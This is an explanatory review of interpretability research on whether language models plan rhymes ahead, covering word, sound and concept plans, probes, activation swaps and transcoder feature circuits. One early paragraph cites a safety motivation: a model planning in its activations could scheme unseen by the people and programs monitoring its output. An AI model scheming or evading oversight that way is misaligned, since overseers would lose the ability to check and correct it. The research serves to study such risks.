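# Which units of representation language models use when planning ahead

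## What it means for a language model to plan a word ahead

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this couplet to study how the model arrives at its rhyme. The model produces text one small piece at a time and is trained only to predict the next piece, yet "rabbit" rhymes, it fits the carrot, and the words before it lead up to it. At the line break, before any of the second line exists, the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) might already represent the word "rabbit", or only the sound the line has to end on, or only the idea of a hungry animal. They might also contain no information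 about the ending that the model later uses to write the line.

Researchers call this kind of preparation latent or implicit planning, as opposed to explicit planning, where a model writes out its plan as text. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that latent planning is worth studying for safety reasons, because a model that plans without writing anything down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output.

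### Where a model could keep a plan

Claude and the other models in this literature are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters. A transformer reads the tokens so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Models differ in how they split text into tokens. Ma and Rui note in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) that Google's Gemma-3 models treat the comma and line break at the end of a verse line as two tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama-3 models treat them as one. In both cases, the token containing the line break, called the newline here, is the last one the model reads before it begins the next line.

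For each token position the model computes a vector, i.e. a long list of numbers, and builds it up over a stack of layers. Gemma-3-27B, for example, has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream. If h(ℓ, i) is the vector at position i after layer ℓ, then:

h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + attention output + MLP output

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, one vector can carry at once the token at its position, how that token sounds, whether a line of verse has just ended, and perhaps a word still to come. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into probabilities for the next token.

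The two added terms come from the MLP and attention layers. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer uses only what the stream contains at a single position to compute something further, and could, for instance, turn a rhyming sound into a preference for certain words. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has a number of heads, and each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then copies in a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights.

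No head can read from a later position, so the vectors at the newline depend only on the text up to that point and stay fixed while the model writes the second line. If they contain anything about the second line's ending, the model computed it in advance. That information can have an effect only if a head at a later position reads it, and that head must be in a higher layer than the one where the information appeared.

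Information about the rhyme can reach the end of the second line in more than one way. An attention head can read the first line's last word directly, or a head at the newline can first copy the rhyme there for later positions to use. Researchers have found heads of both kinds. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found one that, at the newline, puts about 99 per cent of its attention weight on the last word of the first line. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found two heads in the smaller Gemma2 9B that read both the last word and the newline from every position in the second line. The information these heads retrieve matters mainly near the line's end, where MLP layers turn it into predictions of particular tokens. The words already written in the second line also affect how it ends. Once the model has written "like a starving", an animal becomes a likely next word whether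 or not anything at the newline pointed to one.

### Planning, improvisation and the capital of Texas

Lindsey and colleagues contrast two ways a model can end a line on a rhyme, improvising and planning. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes an improvising model as one that chooses the rhyming word only when it must produce it, and a planning model as one that commits to a candidate ending before the line begins and writes towards it.

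A model can end a rhyming line well without planning ahead. At the last position, it can favour words that rhyme and, separately, words that make sense, and then choose a word that does well on both counts. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, reports that the team expected this and set out to show that the model did not plan. The team instead found that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline.

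A line that leads smoothly to its rhyme is, by itself, weak evidence that the model planned the rhyme. Suppose that in the verse a model was trained on, lines that follow a line ending in "light" often end in "night". Those lines will also contain phrases such as "through the" more often than other lines do. A model that has learned this correlation can write "through the" and then "night" without having represented "night" at any earlier point. Researchers therefore need evidence from inside the model, and the definitions of planning they now use refer to internal representations.

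Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for saying that a model plans ahead. First, given an input of n tokens, the model must have a representation of some token or concept t that causes it to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so t is not the next token. They call this forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that licenses t, meaning one in which t fits. This is called backward planning because the model works back from the goal to the words that precede it.

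Their example of why the first condition is not enough is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning. But a model can predict the intervening "is" without knowing the capital of Texas. Unless the Austin representation helped to produce "is", the model has only retrieved the answer early and kept it until it was needed. By contrast, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" rather than "a" only because "accountant" is coming.

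Being able to read a future word from a model's activations is even weaker evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always outputs the same token, or one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations) could probably predict many of either model's future tokens, though neither task requires planning.

Maar and colleagues define planning slightly differently. Forward planning is creating earlier representations that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning is using those representations to generate the words in between. They call planning successful only if the representations help cause the model to produce the goal and the intermediate words make the goal more likely. Under this definition, a model that stores only a rhyming sound can plan forward, because the sound is a property of the goal word.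 Hanna and Ameisen require a representation of a specific token or concept, and on a strict reading a bare sound is neither. In their couplet experiments, however, they treat representations of the rhyme sound as the most likely plans and count the effect of these representations on the final word as forward planning.

### A word, a sound or a meaning

If a representation at the newline does affect how the line ends, it could be a representation of the final word itself. A representation of "rabbit" specifies both the sound and the meaning of the ending, and it makes the model more likely to write "like a starving" before it.

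The model could instead plan a phonetic ending shared by a rhyme family, a set of words that rhyme with one another, such as "night", "light" and "bright". Storing the sound rules out most of the vocabulary but leaves the choice of word for later. It also does little to guide the middle of the line, because the sound of "rabbit" gives the model no reason to compare something to an animal.

The planned unit could also be a semantic concept, roughly that of a small animal that eats carrots. Such a concept could shape the middle of the line quite well, but it could not secure the rhyme alone, since "hare" and "bunny" fit the meaning as well as "rabbit" does. The model would need some other information about the sound before the line ended.

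Studies define these units differently. In the carrot couplet, "rabbit" rhymes with two words, "grab it". Jacopin groups words by everything from the last stressed vowel onward, so the final word "it" does not match "rabbit" under that rule. Hanna and Ameisen compare vowels and final consonants, and separately count looser rhymes that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". Terminology varies too. Lindsey and colleagues write of planned words, while Anthropic's popular account, published on the same day, describes suppressing the "rabbit" concept and injecting the concept "green". "Concept" may just be a friendlier word for a general audience, but a reader could easily conclude that the experiments showed the model plans meanings rather than words.

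The model may also hold several candidates at once. Because the residual stream is a sum, the same vector can contain representations of both "rabbit" and "habit", and Lindsey and colleagues report both at the newline. The two words share an ending but little meaning. If a vector held every word in a rhyme family, it would be hard to distinguish from a vector that held the sound, and perhaps there would be no meaningful difference. A vector that holds only two words that suit the poem is different, because the model has already narrowed the family down.

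### A record of the last word, or a plan for the next one

Rhyme makes evidence of planning harder to interpret because the second line needs the same sound that the first line has just made. Suppose a poem's first line ends in "fright", its second line will end in "night", and a researcher finds the sound of "fright" represented at the newline between them. That representation may be preparation for "night", or it may equally be a trace left by attention heads that routinely read the previous word. Ma and Rui raise the second possibility about their own probes, noting that the newline could accumulate information about the rhyme passively, with no later computation using it.

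This doubt applies much less to a representation of a specific future word. "Rabbit" does not appear in the first line, so a representation of it at the newline cannot be a record of earlier text. It could still be a loose association, since carrots and rabbits often appear together in text, but "habit" is harder to explain that way.

To tell whether stored information is a plan or only a record, researchers change it and check whether the ending changes too, which it often does not. Ma and Rui could decode rhyme information at the newline in many of the models they tested, but replacing the newline's contents reliably redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. Jacopin compared poems that were identical except for the last word before the newline. In the small open model Gemma 2 2B, the newline's vectors differed with that word, but swapping them left the later rhyme essentially unchanged,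 so the model made no detectable use of this information for rhyming.

An intervention on a model's representations can change its rhyme even if the model did not plan ahead. A model could reach the end of the second line, look back at the sound of "fright" in the first line, and only then pick "night". Altering the stored sound of "fright" would change the rhyme, although the model had not planned it. Hanna and Ameisen describe something close to this in the larger Qwen-3 models, where attention returns to the first line's ending only when the second line is nearly over. By Maar and colleagues' definition, a predictable change of rhyme after such an intervention is evidence of successful forward planning, but it does not rule out a late look-up. To rule that out, the intervention must also change the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suit the new ending.

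A finding about the newline can therefore show what information is present there, whether the model uses it, or in what unit the model stores it. A study may answer one of these questions without answering the other two.

### Why couplets became the standard test

Maar and colleagues chose rhyme for studying planning because general principles determine what kind of word the model should prepare and where it should fall, while the tokens just before that word do not determine it. In a couplet, the word comes at the end of the second line and must rhyme with the end of the first. In most other text, an experimenter cannot tell which later word the model should be preparing or where it should fall.

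The form also has practical advantages. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the second rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the newline, which leaves room to observe backward planning. An experimenter can replace "fright" with "fear" in the first line, keep everything else constant, and observe the effect on the second. A program can score thousands of lines with the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, a standard list of English words and their pronunciations, although the dictionary misses some valid rhymes.

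Rhyming is hard to study in weak models because they seldom rhyme. Jacopin's small open models never rhymed when given a bare prompt, but did so 78 per cent of the time when the prompt included rhyming lines. The task is also biased towards sound. Any model that rhymes must carry the first line's sound forward somehow, so its activations will contain that sound whether or not the model plans in units of sound. Questions with one-word answers avoid this bias, because nothing in "Someone who handles financial records" sounds like "accountant". However, they leave little distance over which to plan, since often the only word between the question and the answer is "a" or "an".

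## What each account predicts in an experiment

A plan for a word, a plan for a sound and a plan for a meaning can all produce the same line of verse, so their differences are easier to see in terms of probability. Let x be the context, meaning the couplet's first line and whatever the model has written of the second, and let w be the second rhyme word. Let q(w | x) be the probability the model would give w if it didn't need to rhyme and only topic and grammar mattered. An experimenter can't observe q directly, but could estimate it roughly by asking the model for unrhymed lines on the same topic.

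### The three accounts in symbols

A word plan fixes one ending, w*:

P(w | x) = 1 if w = w*, and 0 otherwise

If the newline stored a single word that settled the ending, every second line sampled after a given first line would end with that word, even if the rest of the line varied, because the newline's vectors are the same in every sample. When the endings vary, the newline must hold several weighted candidates, or part of the choice must be made at later positions.

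A sound plan restricts w to a rhyme family R and leaves the rest to the context:

P(w | x) = q(w | x) ÷ (sum of q(v | x) over all words v in R), for w in R, and 0 for every other word

The plan removes the words that do not rhyme. The remaining words keep their relative probabilities, which depend on topic and grammar.

A concept plan favours words close in meaning to some concept c, whatever they sound like. One simple way to write it is:

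P(w | x) is proportional to q(w | x) × exp(β × s(w, c))

Here s(w, c) measures how similar w and c are in meaning, and β sets how strongly the plan counts. The formula has no term for sound, so something else would have to produce the rhyme.

### The carrot couplet with invented numbers

Suppose the model completes the carrot couplet by planning only a sound. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

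| Ending | Topic and grammar alone | With the sound plan |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | 8% | 80% |
| habit | 1.8% | 18% |
| other rhymes for "grab it" | 0.2% | 2% |
| bunny | 12% | 0% |
| all other words | 78% | 0% |

The rhyming words together have 10 per cent of the probability before the plan applies, so the plan multiplies each word's probability by ten. "Rabbit" then ends the line 80 per cent of the time, although the model has stored nothing about rabbits. The carrot makes "rabbit" likely, and the rhyme rules out "bunny", which would otherwise have been more likely. A researcher who saw only the finished lines could easily mistake this for a plan to write "rabbit".

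A probe can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the newline's vector contains the sound and the topic separately, and the model does not combine them until the end of the line. A linear probe trained to predict the final word adds up evidence from all parts of the vector, so the probe itself could combine the two and predict "rabbit" most of the time. The word would be readable from the newline even though the model does not use it as a unit there.

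Probes for a rhyme family have a different weakness. Ma and Rui found that probes at the end of the first line perform best in early layers, which they take as a sign that the identity of the first rhyme word is present from the start. A probe could therefore assign "fright" and "tight" to one family by memorizing which words belong to it, without using their shared sound. Testing the probe on words absent from its training data would guard against this.

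Changing the topic while keeping the rhyme would separate a word plan from a sound plan. For example, a second couplet could begin "He saw the wine and had to grab it", with topic and grammar giving "habit" a probability of 3.6 per cent, "rabbit" 0.2 per cent and the other rhymes 0.2 per cent in total. A sound plan would then produce "habit" 90 per cent of the time, because "habit" has 3.6 of the 4 per cent that goes to rhymes. The test would be to replace the activations at the newline with those from the carrot couplet. This would change nothing if the activations hold only the sound, which is the same in both couplets, but it would make the line about wine end in "rabbit" if they hold the word.

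In practice, the transplant would probably bring some of the carrot topic with it, so the experimenter would also have to check whether vegetables and animals appear elsewhere in the line. Jacopin and Ma and Rui took their transplants from poems with a different rhyme. Those transplants change the sound and any planned word together, so they cannot be used for this comparison.

### Which factor an intervention moves

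If each word belongs to one rhyme family, then for any w in R:

P(w | x) = P(R | x) × P(w | R, x)

The first factor is the chance that the line ends on the right sound. The second is the share of those endings that are w. The equation holds for any model, whether or not it plans, and it lets an experimenter measure two quantities instead of one.

In the carrot couplet, the factors are 1 and 0.8. An intervention that erased the stored sound would reduce the first to 0.1 and leave the second unchanged. "Rabbit" would fall to 8 per cent and "habit" to 1.8 per cent, in the same ratio as before. An intervention that removed only "rabbit" from a set of stored candidates would leave the first factor at 1 and raise "habit" to 90 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku resembles the second case. Maar and colleagues recount that suppressing the "rabbit" representation made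 endings such as "habit" much more common. The rhyme survived, so something other than the "rabbit" representation also carried the sound.

Interventions that cross from one rhyme family to another are harder to interpret because they change both the family and the word. If a researcher injects "green" into the carrot couplet and the line ends in "green", either account could explain the result. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at how often each word in the new family appears over many trials. If the model plans a sound, "green" would appear only at its usual rate, alongside "seen" and "queen", whereas if it plans a word, nearly all the lines would end in "green".

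The choice of score can hide this distinction. For each pair of families, Maar and colleagues sampled 1,000 couplets, 50 for each of 20 first lines, and counted any ending from the target family as a success. That score measures P(R) but not the second factor, a word's share of its family. Lindsey and colleagues counted lines that ended in the injected word itself, which happened in 70 per cent of 25 poems. Since P(R) cannot exceed 1, the injected word's share of its family must have been at least 70 per cent on average.

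A pure sound plan could reach such a share only if the context already favoured the word, which is unlikely for a word taken from an unrelated poem. Even so, the result shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can use a word placed at the newline, but not whether the model puts one there unaided.

The second factor can also change indirectly, because a new sound may change the middle of the line, which may then favour a different word within the family. To measure the direct effect, an experimenter can keep the second line's text fixed up to its last word and compare the probabilities at that point. In a related check on a counting question, Maar and colleagues inserted the changed verb by hand and found that the verb alone did not produce the changed answer.

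### Tests that separate the accounts

In each test below, the experimenter replaces the representation the model forms when it is on course to produce one word with the representation it forms when it is on course to produce another. The entries are inferences from the formulas above and assume that the model uses the stored plan and that the swap changes nothing else.

| Swap | Word plan | Sound plan | Concept plan | Tried on language models? |
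|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family: "night" to "light" | Ends in "light" | No change | Favours words about light, rhyming or not | Yes, in couplets |
| Synonyms: "rabbit" to "bunny" | Ends in "bunny" | Any suitable rhyme for "bunny" | No change | No known test |
| Homophones: "night" to "knight" | Ends in "knight" | No change | Favours words about knights | Only as a judgement task |
| Similar spelling, different sound: "cough" to "dough" | Ends in "dough" | Any suitable rhyme for "dough", such as "snow" | Favours words about baking | For "a" and "an", not for rhyme |
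| Another language: a plan for "rabbit" moved into a French poem | The English word "rabbit" | A French word with a similar ending, such as "habite" | "Lapin", the French for rabbit | In part, for Spanish articles |
| Middle of the line, after "night" to "light" | Phrases that lead to "light" in particular | No change | Phrases about light, which would suit "lamp" too | In a few examples; larger couplet tests score only the rhyme |

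No single row is enough to tell the accounts apart. "Night" and "light" are different words with different meanings, so a shift from one to the other could come from a word plan or a concept plan. It could even come from a sound plan, if the replacement representation also brings in a brighter topic and so changes q. Maar and colleagues ran this test on two Gemma models and found a weaker effect than for steering between families. The homophone test is stricter in one respect, because a model might store a word's whole pronunciation, including its first consonant, which would distinguish "night" from "light" but not from "knight".

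#### Sound against spelling

English spelling follows sound so closely that what looks like a unit of sound may be a unit of spelling. "Night", "light" and "bright", for example, share the letters "ight" as well as a rhyme. The closest published attempt to separate the two is Kim and Lee (2026), *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (allomorphs are alternative forms of one word or ending). It studied how three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B, choose between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier on token embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token, using words whose first letter and first sound agree, such as "banana" and "apple".

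They then tested the classifier on exceptions such as "hour" and "heir", which take "an", and "one" and "university", which take "a". A classifier that had learned only the first letter would get them all wrong. Theirs classified all 41 correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma.

To test whether the models use this information, Kim and Lee generated 500 artificial token vectors that resembled those of real words. They varied each vector only along the direction the classifier had found, then had the models translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." that contained the artificial token. Moving along the direction shifted all three models from "a" towards "an", and the models could not have memorised which article to use because the artificial tokens never appeared in their training data.

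Whether the direction represents sound is less certain. Kim and Lee took their labels from patterns in Wikipedia text, not from recorded pronunciations, so the direction could represent "takes 'an'" rather than "begins with a vowel sound". When they asked the models whether the artificial noun began with a vowel sound, moving along the direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. They interpret this as a gap between the sound information a model uses in writing and what it can report, but the result is also consistent with the direction representing only "takes 'an'".

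The equivalent test for couplets could use first lines ending in "height", "weight" and "kite". "Height" shares five letters with "weight" but rhymes with "kite". Swapping the newline's contents between the "height" and "kite" versions should leave the rhyme unchanged if the unit is a sound.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that models trained on text organise words by sound. It compares the failures of vision-language models with those of people with aphasia, who may substitute a word that sounds like the one they want. The models showed no matching pattern for these errors, and the measure for sound categories stayed flat across all 40 layers, while the one for word meaning peaked at layer 22. A model could still learn rhyme families from verse without organising words by sound more widely, since poems show directly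 which words rhyme.

#### Judging sounds and writing with them

Mandarin suits the homophone test because many characters share a pronunciation but differ in form and meaning. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026) uses sentences stating that two characters have the same initial consonant, final and tone. One correct pair is 摆, "to place", and 百, "hundred", both pronounced bǎi. A false version substitutes a character that differs in one of these features, such as 白, "white", which has a different tone. The study also steers the models' representations of initials, finals and tones and measures how the output probabilities change. However, the models are only judging sounds in this task and have no later word to prepare.

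Results from judgement tasks may not carry over to planning. *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) asked language models to mark the rhymes in poems in seven languages. In every language they scored well below rhymeTagger, a fairly simple machine-learning program, although such models write rhymed verse competently. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) describes similar trouble in Greek. In one configuration, Claude 4.5 mistook two different words that sound the same for a repetition of one word. Only one configuration identified the rhyme between ορθός and φως, which end in the same sound but spell its vowel differently. These are two of nine cases. A model that fails such questions may still use sound when it writes, as Kim and Lee's models perhaps do.

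#### Synonyms and other languages

Fewer experiments test for a concept plan. Hanna and Ameisen found that features active before a Spanish article sometimes also fire on the English word for the upcoming noun, which suggests a meaning shared between languages. Kim and Lee found similar results in English, Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, but they used a separate model for each language, so their experiments do not show whether one representation serves several languages.

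The synonym test in the table would need two first lines about the same carrot, one ending in "grab it" to rhyme with "rabbit" and the other ending in "funny" to rhyme with "bunny". If the model represents only the concept of a rabbit at the newline, swapping the newline activations between the two prompts should not change either ending.

Failing to find a concept plan would be only weak evidence that the model doesn't have one. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that rhyme groups have their own features in the transcoders it examined, while cooking terms and types of code have no comparable clusters. It attributes the rhyme features to the amount of verse on the web, and does not conclude that models cannot plan in the other domains. A search for plans among transcoder features is therefore more likely to find plans for sounds than plans for meanings, whichever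 the model uses.

#### The middle of the line

A sound plan can influence the middle of a line more than one might expect. Suppose the model favours middles from which it can easily reach a rhyme. If m stands for the words in the middle, then:

P(m | R) is proportional to q(m) × (sum of q(v | m) over all words v in R)

If the model has stored the sound of "night", this rule favours "in the dead of", because "night" often follows that phrase. The text then looks as if the model had planned the word "night", although the plan contained only its sound.

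The two larger tests of this kind cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, had the model supply the last word again, and counted how often it came from the right family. Hanna and Ameisen compared the middles a model wrote with and without steering to see which led to the new rhyme more often. Counting exact words would not help, since "in the dead of" leads to "night" under either account. The experimenter has to replace the planned word with another from the same family and see whether the middle changes to fit the new word.

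When "rabbit" was suppressed in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The rhyme stayed the same, but the last word and the phrase before it both changed. A plan that specified only the rhyme sound does not explain this. However, this is only one couplet, and the suppressed representation could have been the concept of a rabbit rather than the word.

### Sounds that select words, and words that select sounds

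The accounts can also be combined. Before the second line begins, a model might take the sound from "grab it", use it to retrieve "rabbit" and "habit", and rank them by topic. In the invented example, the newline would then hold "rabbit" at 80 per cent and "habit" at 18 per cent. A pure sound plan gives the same percentages by the same formula, but the model does the calculation at the end of the line instead of at the newline.

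Under this mixed account, changing the sound early enough should replace all the candidate words. Suppressing one candidate should promote the others and leave the sound unchanged. The sound should also appear in lower layers than the words, or at an earlier position. Moving the newline's contents from the carrot couplet to the wine couplet would again be informative, because "rabbit" would carry over only if the model had already ranked its candidates.

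In Kim and Lee's account of "a" and "an", planning goes in the opposite direction, from a word to a sound. They trained a linear map to turn the model's state just before the article into its state one token later, when it is about to produce the noun. At the best layers, the five most likely tokens decoded from the predicted state included the actual next word about 90 per cent of the time. They then used the map to locate the sound direction in the earlier state, and changing the state's component along that direction reversed 84 to 90 per cent of article choices at the best layers. The model thus seems to predict a noun first and then select the article that fits the noun's first sound. Kim and Lee note that they inferred this using an added probe and have not traced the computation itself. Rhyme cannot work entirely this way, because the first line supplies the sound before the model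 has any candidate word for the second.

In a third combination, the model could store no word, only the sound of "grab it" and, separately, the concept of a small animal that eats carrots. "Rabbit" is almost the only English word that fits both, so the pair would behave much like a word plan. Removing the sound should produce "bunny" or "hare", and removing the concept should produce "habit", as happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

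Words that share a rhyme and most of their meaning, such as "gleam" and "beam", would help test whether a model stores words or only a sound and a meaning. Replacing a plan for "gleam" with a plan for "beam" should change the ending if the model stores words, and should make little difference otherwise. The homophone test does not help here, because "night" and "knight" differ in meaning.

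## How sparse transcoders turn activations into named features

To replace a plan for "gleam" with a plan for "beam", a researcher must first find each plan in a vector of several thousand numbers. The neurons inside the MLP layers are hard to use for this because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

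A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the spreading by rewriting an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) develops a variant called a transcoder, which two earlier groups had proposed but not explored. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and reconstructs the layer's output, rather than reconstructing its own input as a sparse autoencoder does. It therefore describes a step of computation, such as the step from the sound of "grab it" to a preference for "rabbit".

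### The encoder and the decoder

Let h be the vector that enters an MLP layer at one token position. The transcoder first computes:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature, and the row's dot product with h measures how well h matches that feature. The bias b_enc sets how good the match has to be, and the function f turns low values into zeros. With the common choice ReLU, for instance, every negative value becomes zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The second step is:

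ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_dec has one column for each feature, called the feature's decoder vector. When a feature is active, it adds this vector to the output, scaled by the feature's activation. Each feature also has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active. The two vectors need not be similar.

A transcoder has many more features than the vector has numbers. The ones that Hanna and Ameisen used for Qwen-3 have 163,840 in each layer. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the transcoder, to minimise:

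loss = ‖MLP(h) − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its weight. Nothing in the loss refers to words, sounds or meanings, so people have to check afterwards whether the features are readable. Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder with a sparse autoencoder, both trained on the small open model Pythia-410M. They examined 50 random features from each, without knowing which of the two a feature came from, and saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

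### What a cross-layer transcoder changes

Models often amplify the same information over several layers. Transcoders trained separately on each layer then produce chains of near-identical features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper behind the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, instead train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the reconstruction for layer ℓ is:

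ŷ(ℓ) = sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) z(k)

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can use one feature in place of a chain of single-layer transcoder features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in layer 1.

The shorter path is easier to read but may be less faithful. In the same example, the single-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another from layer to layer, which the CLT's version does not show. Similarly, if a model choosing a rhyme narrows a sound down to a word over several layers, a CLT might show the whole process as one early feature, and whoever labels that feature would have to call it either a sound or a word.

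### How to compute a feature circuit

A feature circuit explains one output on one prompt. The researcher runs the model on the prompt, then replaces each MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction. Because the reconstruction alone isn't accurate enough, the researcher also adds back whatever the transcoder missed, as a fixed error term. Without this correction, Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on only about half of a set of fairly hard test prompts. With it, the replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only on that prompt.

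They also hold two other things fixed at the values from the original run. One is the attention pattern, meaning the weights that the heads assign. The other is the set of normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model rescales its vectors between steps. With these frozen, one feature influences the input of another only through multiplication by constants and addition. For two single-layer transcoder features at the same position, Dunefsky and colleagues give the effect of an earlier feature s on a later feature t as:

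effect of s on t = z_s × (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)

Suppose a feature for the sound "-ight" has an activation of 2, and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.3 with the encoder vector of a feature that promotes "night". The sound feature then adds 0.6 to the input of the "night" feature. Only the 2 depends on the prompt, because the 0.3 comes from the trained weights. If the two features are at different positions, an attention head must carry the effect, and the calculation also includes the head's frozen attention weight and the fixed matrix it applies to what it copies.

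The researcher computes every effect on the output token, then every effect on the features that contributed to it, and so on back to the prompt. The full graph can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove about nine tenths of the nodes and lose about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains.

### What the circuit leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a circuit can show what information a head copied but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The circuit traced the answer "B" back to the letter labelling that option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In a couplet, a circuit could similarly show the sound of the first rhyme word being copied to a position near the end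 of the second line without showing why the model attended to that word.

Error terms are a second gap. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. In a circuit, the part it fails to reconstruct appears as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation. If part of a plan for "rabbit" fell into the error at the newline, the circuit would show its effects without identifying what it represented. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either missing features or a lack of planning could explain the other half.

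A transcoder may also lack a feature for information that is present in the model. It is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output, so if rhyme information passes through the newline without affecting any MLP output there, a feature that detects it would not reduce the training error. A probe reads the residual stream directly and could still find that information, so the two methods can disagree about the newline even when both work correctly.

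### Two sources for a label

Researchers label a feature using two kinds of evidence. They run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the feature most, which is evidence about its encoder. They also take the dot product of its decoder vector with each token's output vector and list the tokens the feature promotes most. Features in early layers that respond to one word are easy to label, as are features in late layers that promote one word, which Ameisen and colleagues call "say X" features. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

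When a feature is involved in planning, the two kinds of evidence can suggest different interpretations. A feature that is active at the newline and leads the model to end the line with "rabbit" may respond most strongly to ordinary sentences about rabbits, in which the word has already appeared. Hanna and Ameisen found this for their planning features, which seem to represent the word itself and are not specific to planning. The sentences that activate such a feature most strongly identify the word but don't show that the model prepares it in advance.

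The passages that activate a feature may instead be line breaks in poems where "rabbit" comes later, and a researcher might label the feature from what follows. Ameisen and colleagues made this kind of mistake with arithmetic. They thought one feature meant that a sum ended in 5, because a 5 came next in the passages, but it responded to inputs where one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. In the same way, a researcher could think a feature represents a plan when it only records the first rhyme word.

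The promoted tokens are also misleading because they reflect a feature's effect on the next token, whereas a planned word should come several tokens later. A feature that strongly promoted "rabbit" at the newline would tend to make "rabbit" the first word of the second line, and Jacopin saw this happen with other words when steering small models. A plan would reach later positions through attention heads, which the list of promoted tokens doesn't account for, so a planning feature's list could look like noise.

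For larger studies, researchers turn these judgements into rules, which can determine in advance the unit they find. In their tests with "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen counted an active feature as relevant to planning if it promoted the planned word or the beginning of it, or if the word occurred in five of the ten passages that most activated the feature. For couplets, they looked for sounds, requiring the ten tokens that most activated a feature to be short and at least seven of them to begin with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. They also rejected any feature that responded to a single word in more than five of the ten. Because the first rule selects for words and the second for sounds, we cannot tell from the number of features each finds which unit the model uses.

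### Tracing back from a completion, or scanning the decoder

The way researchers find features also affects which unit they report. Lindsey and colleagues started from a line the model had written and used a feature circuit to trace its final word back to the newline. Every feature found this way was active on that prompt and had some computed influence on the output. Researchers label these features only after finding them, so a feature could turn out to represent a sound, a word or something they did not expect. However, each search covers only one completion, and pruning may remove a feature for a candidate the model considered and dropped because it had too little influence on the output.

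Jacopin had no tools for computing circuits with the CLTs he used, so he scanned their decoder vectors. He compared each vector with the whole vocabulary and kept the features whose most promoted tokens were clean English words. He looked up those words in a pronouncing dictionary and grouped the features by rhyme. For one Gemma 2 2B transcoder with 426,000 features, this left 287 features, covering 98 words in 35 rhyme groups.

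The scan is fast and needs no particular prompt, but it can only find "say X" features. It would miss a planning feature that works through attention without promoting its word directly. It might also miss features for parts of a sound. In Qwen-3, one feature represents the vowel in "-ayed" and another represents the final "d", and Hanna and Ameisen note that such features respond mostly to fragments of words. If the decoders of these features also promote fragments, a filter for whole words would discard them.

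A scan also doesn't show when a feature is active. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme that Jacopin tested, the features he steered with were inactive at the final token of the prompt, where steering worked best. The decoder label correctly predicted which word would become more likely, but the model had not been using those features at that position. The experiment therefore showed the effect of adding their vectors but gave no evidence about the model's own planning.

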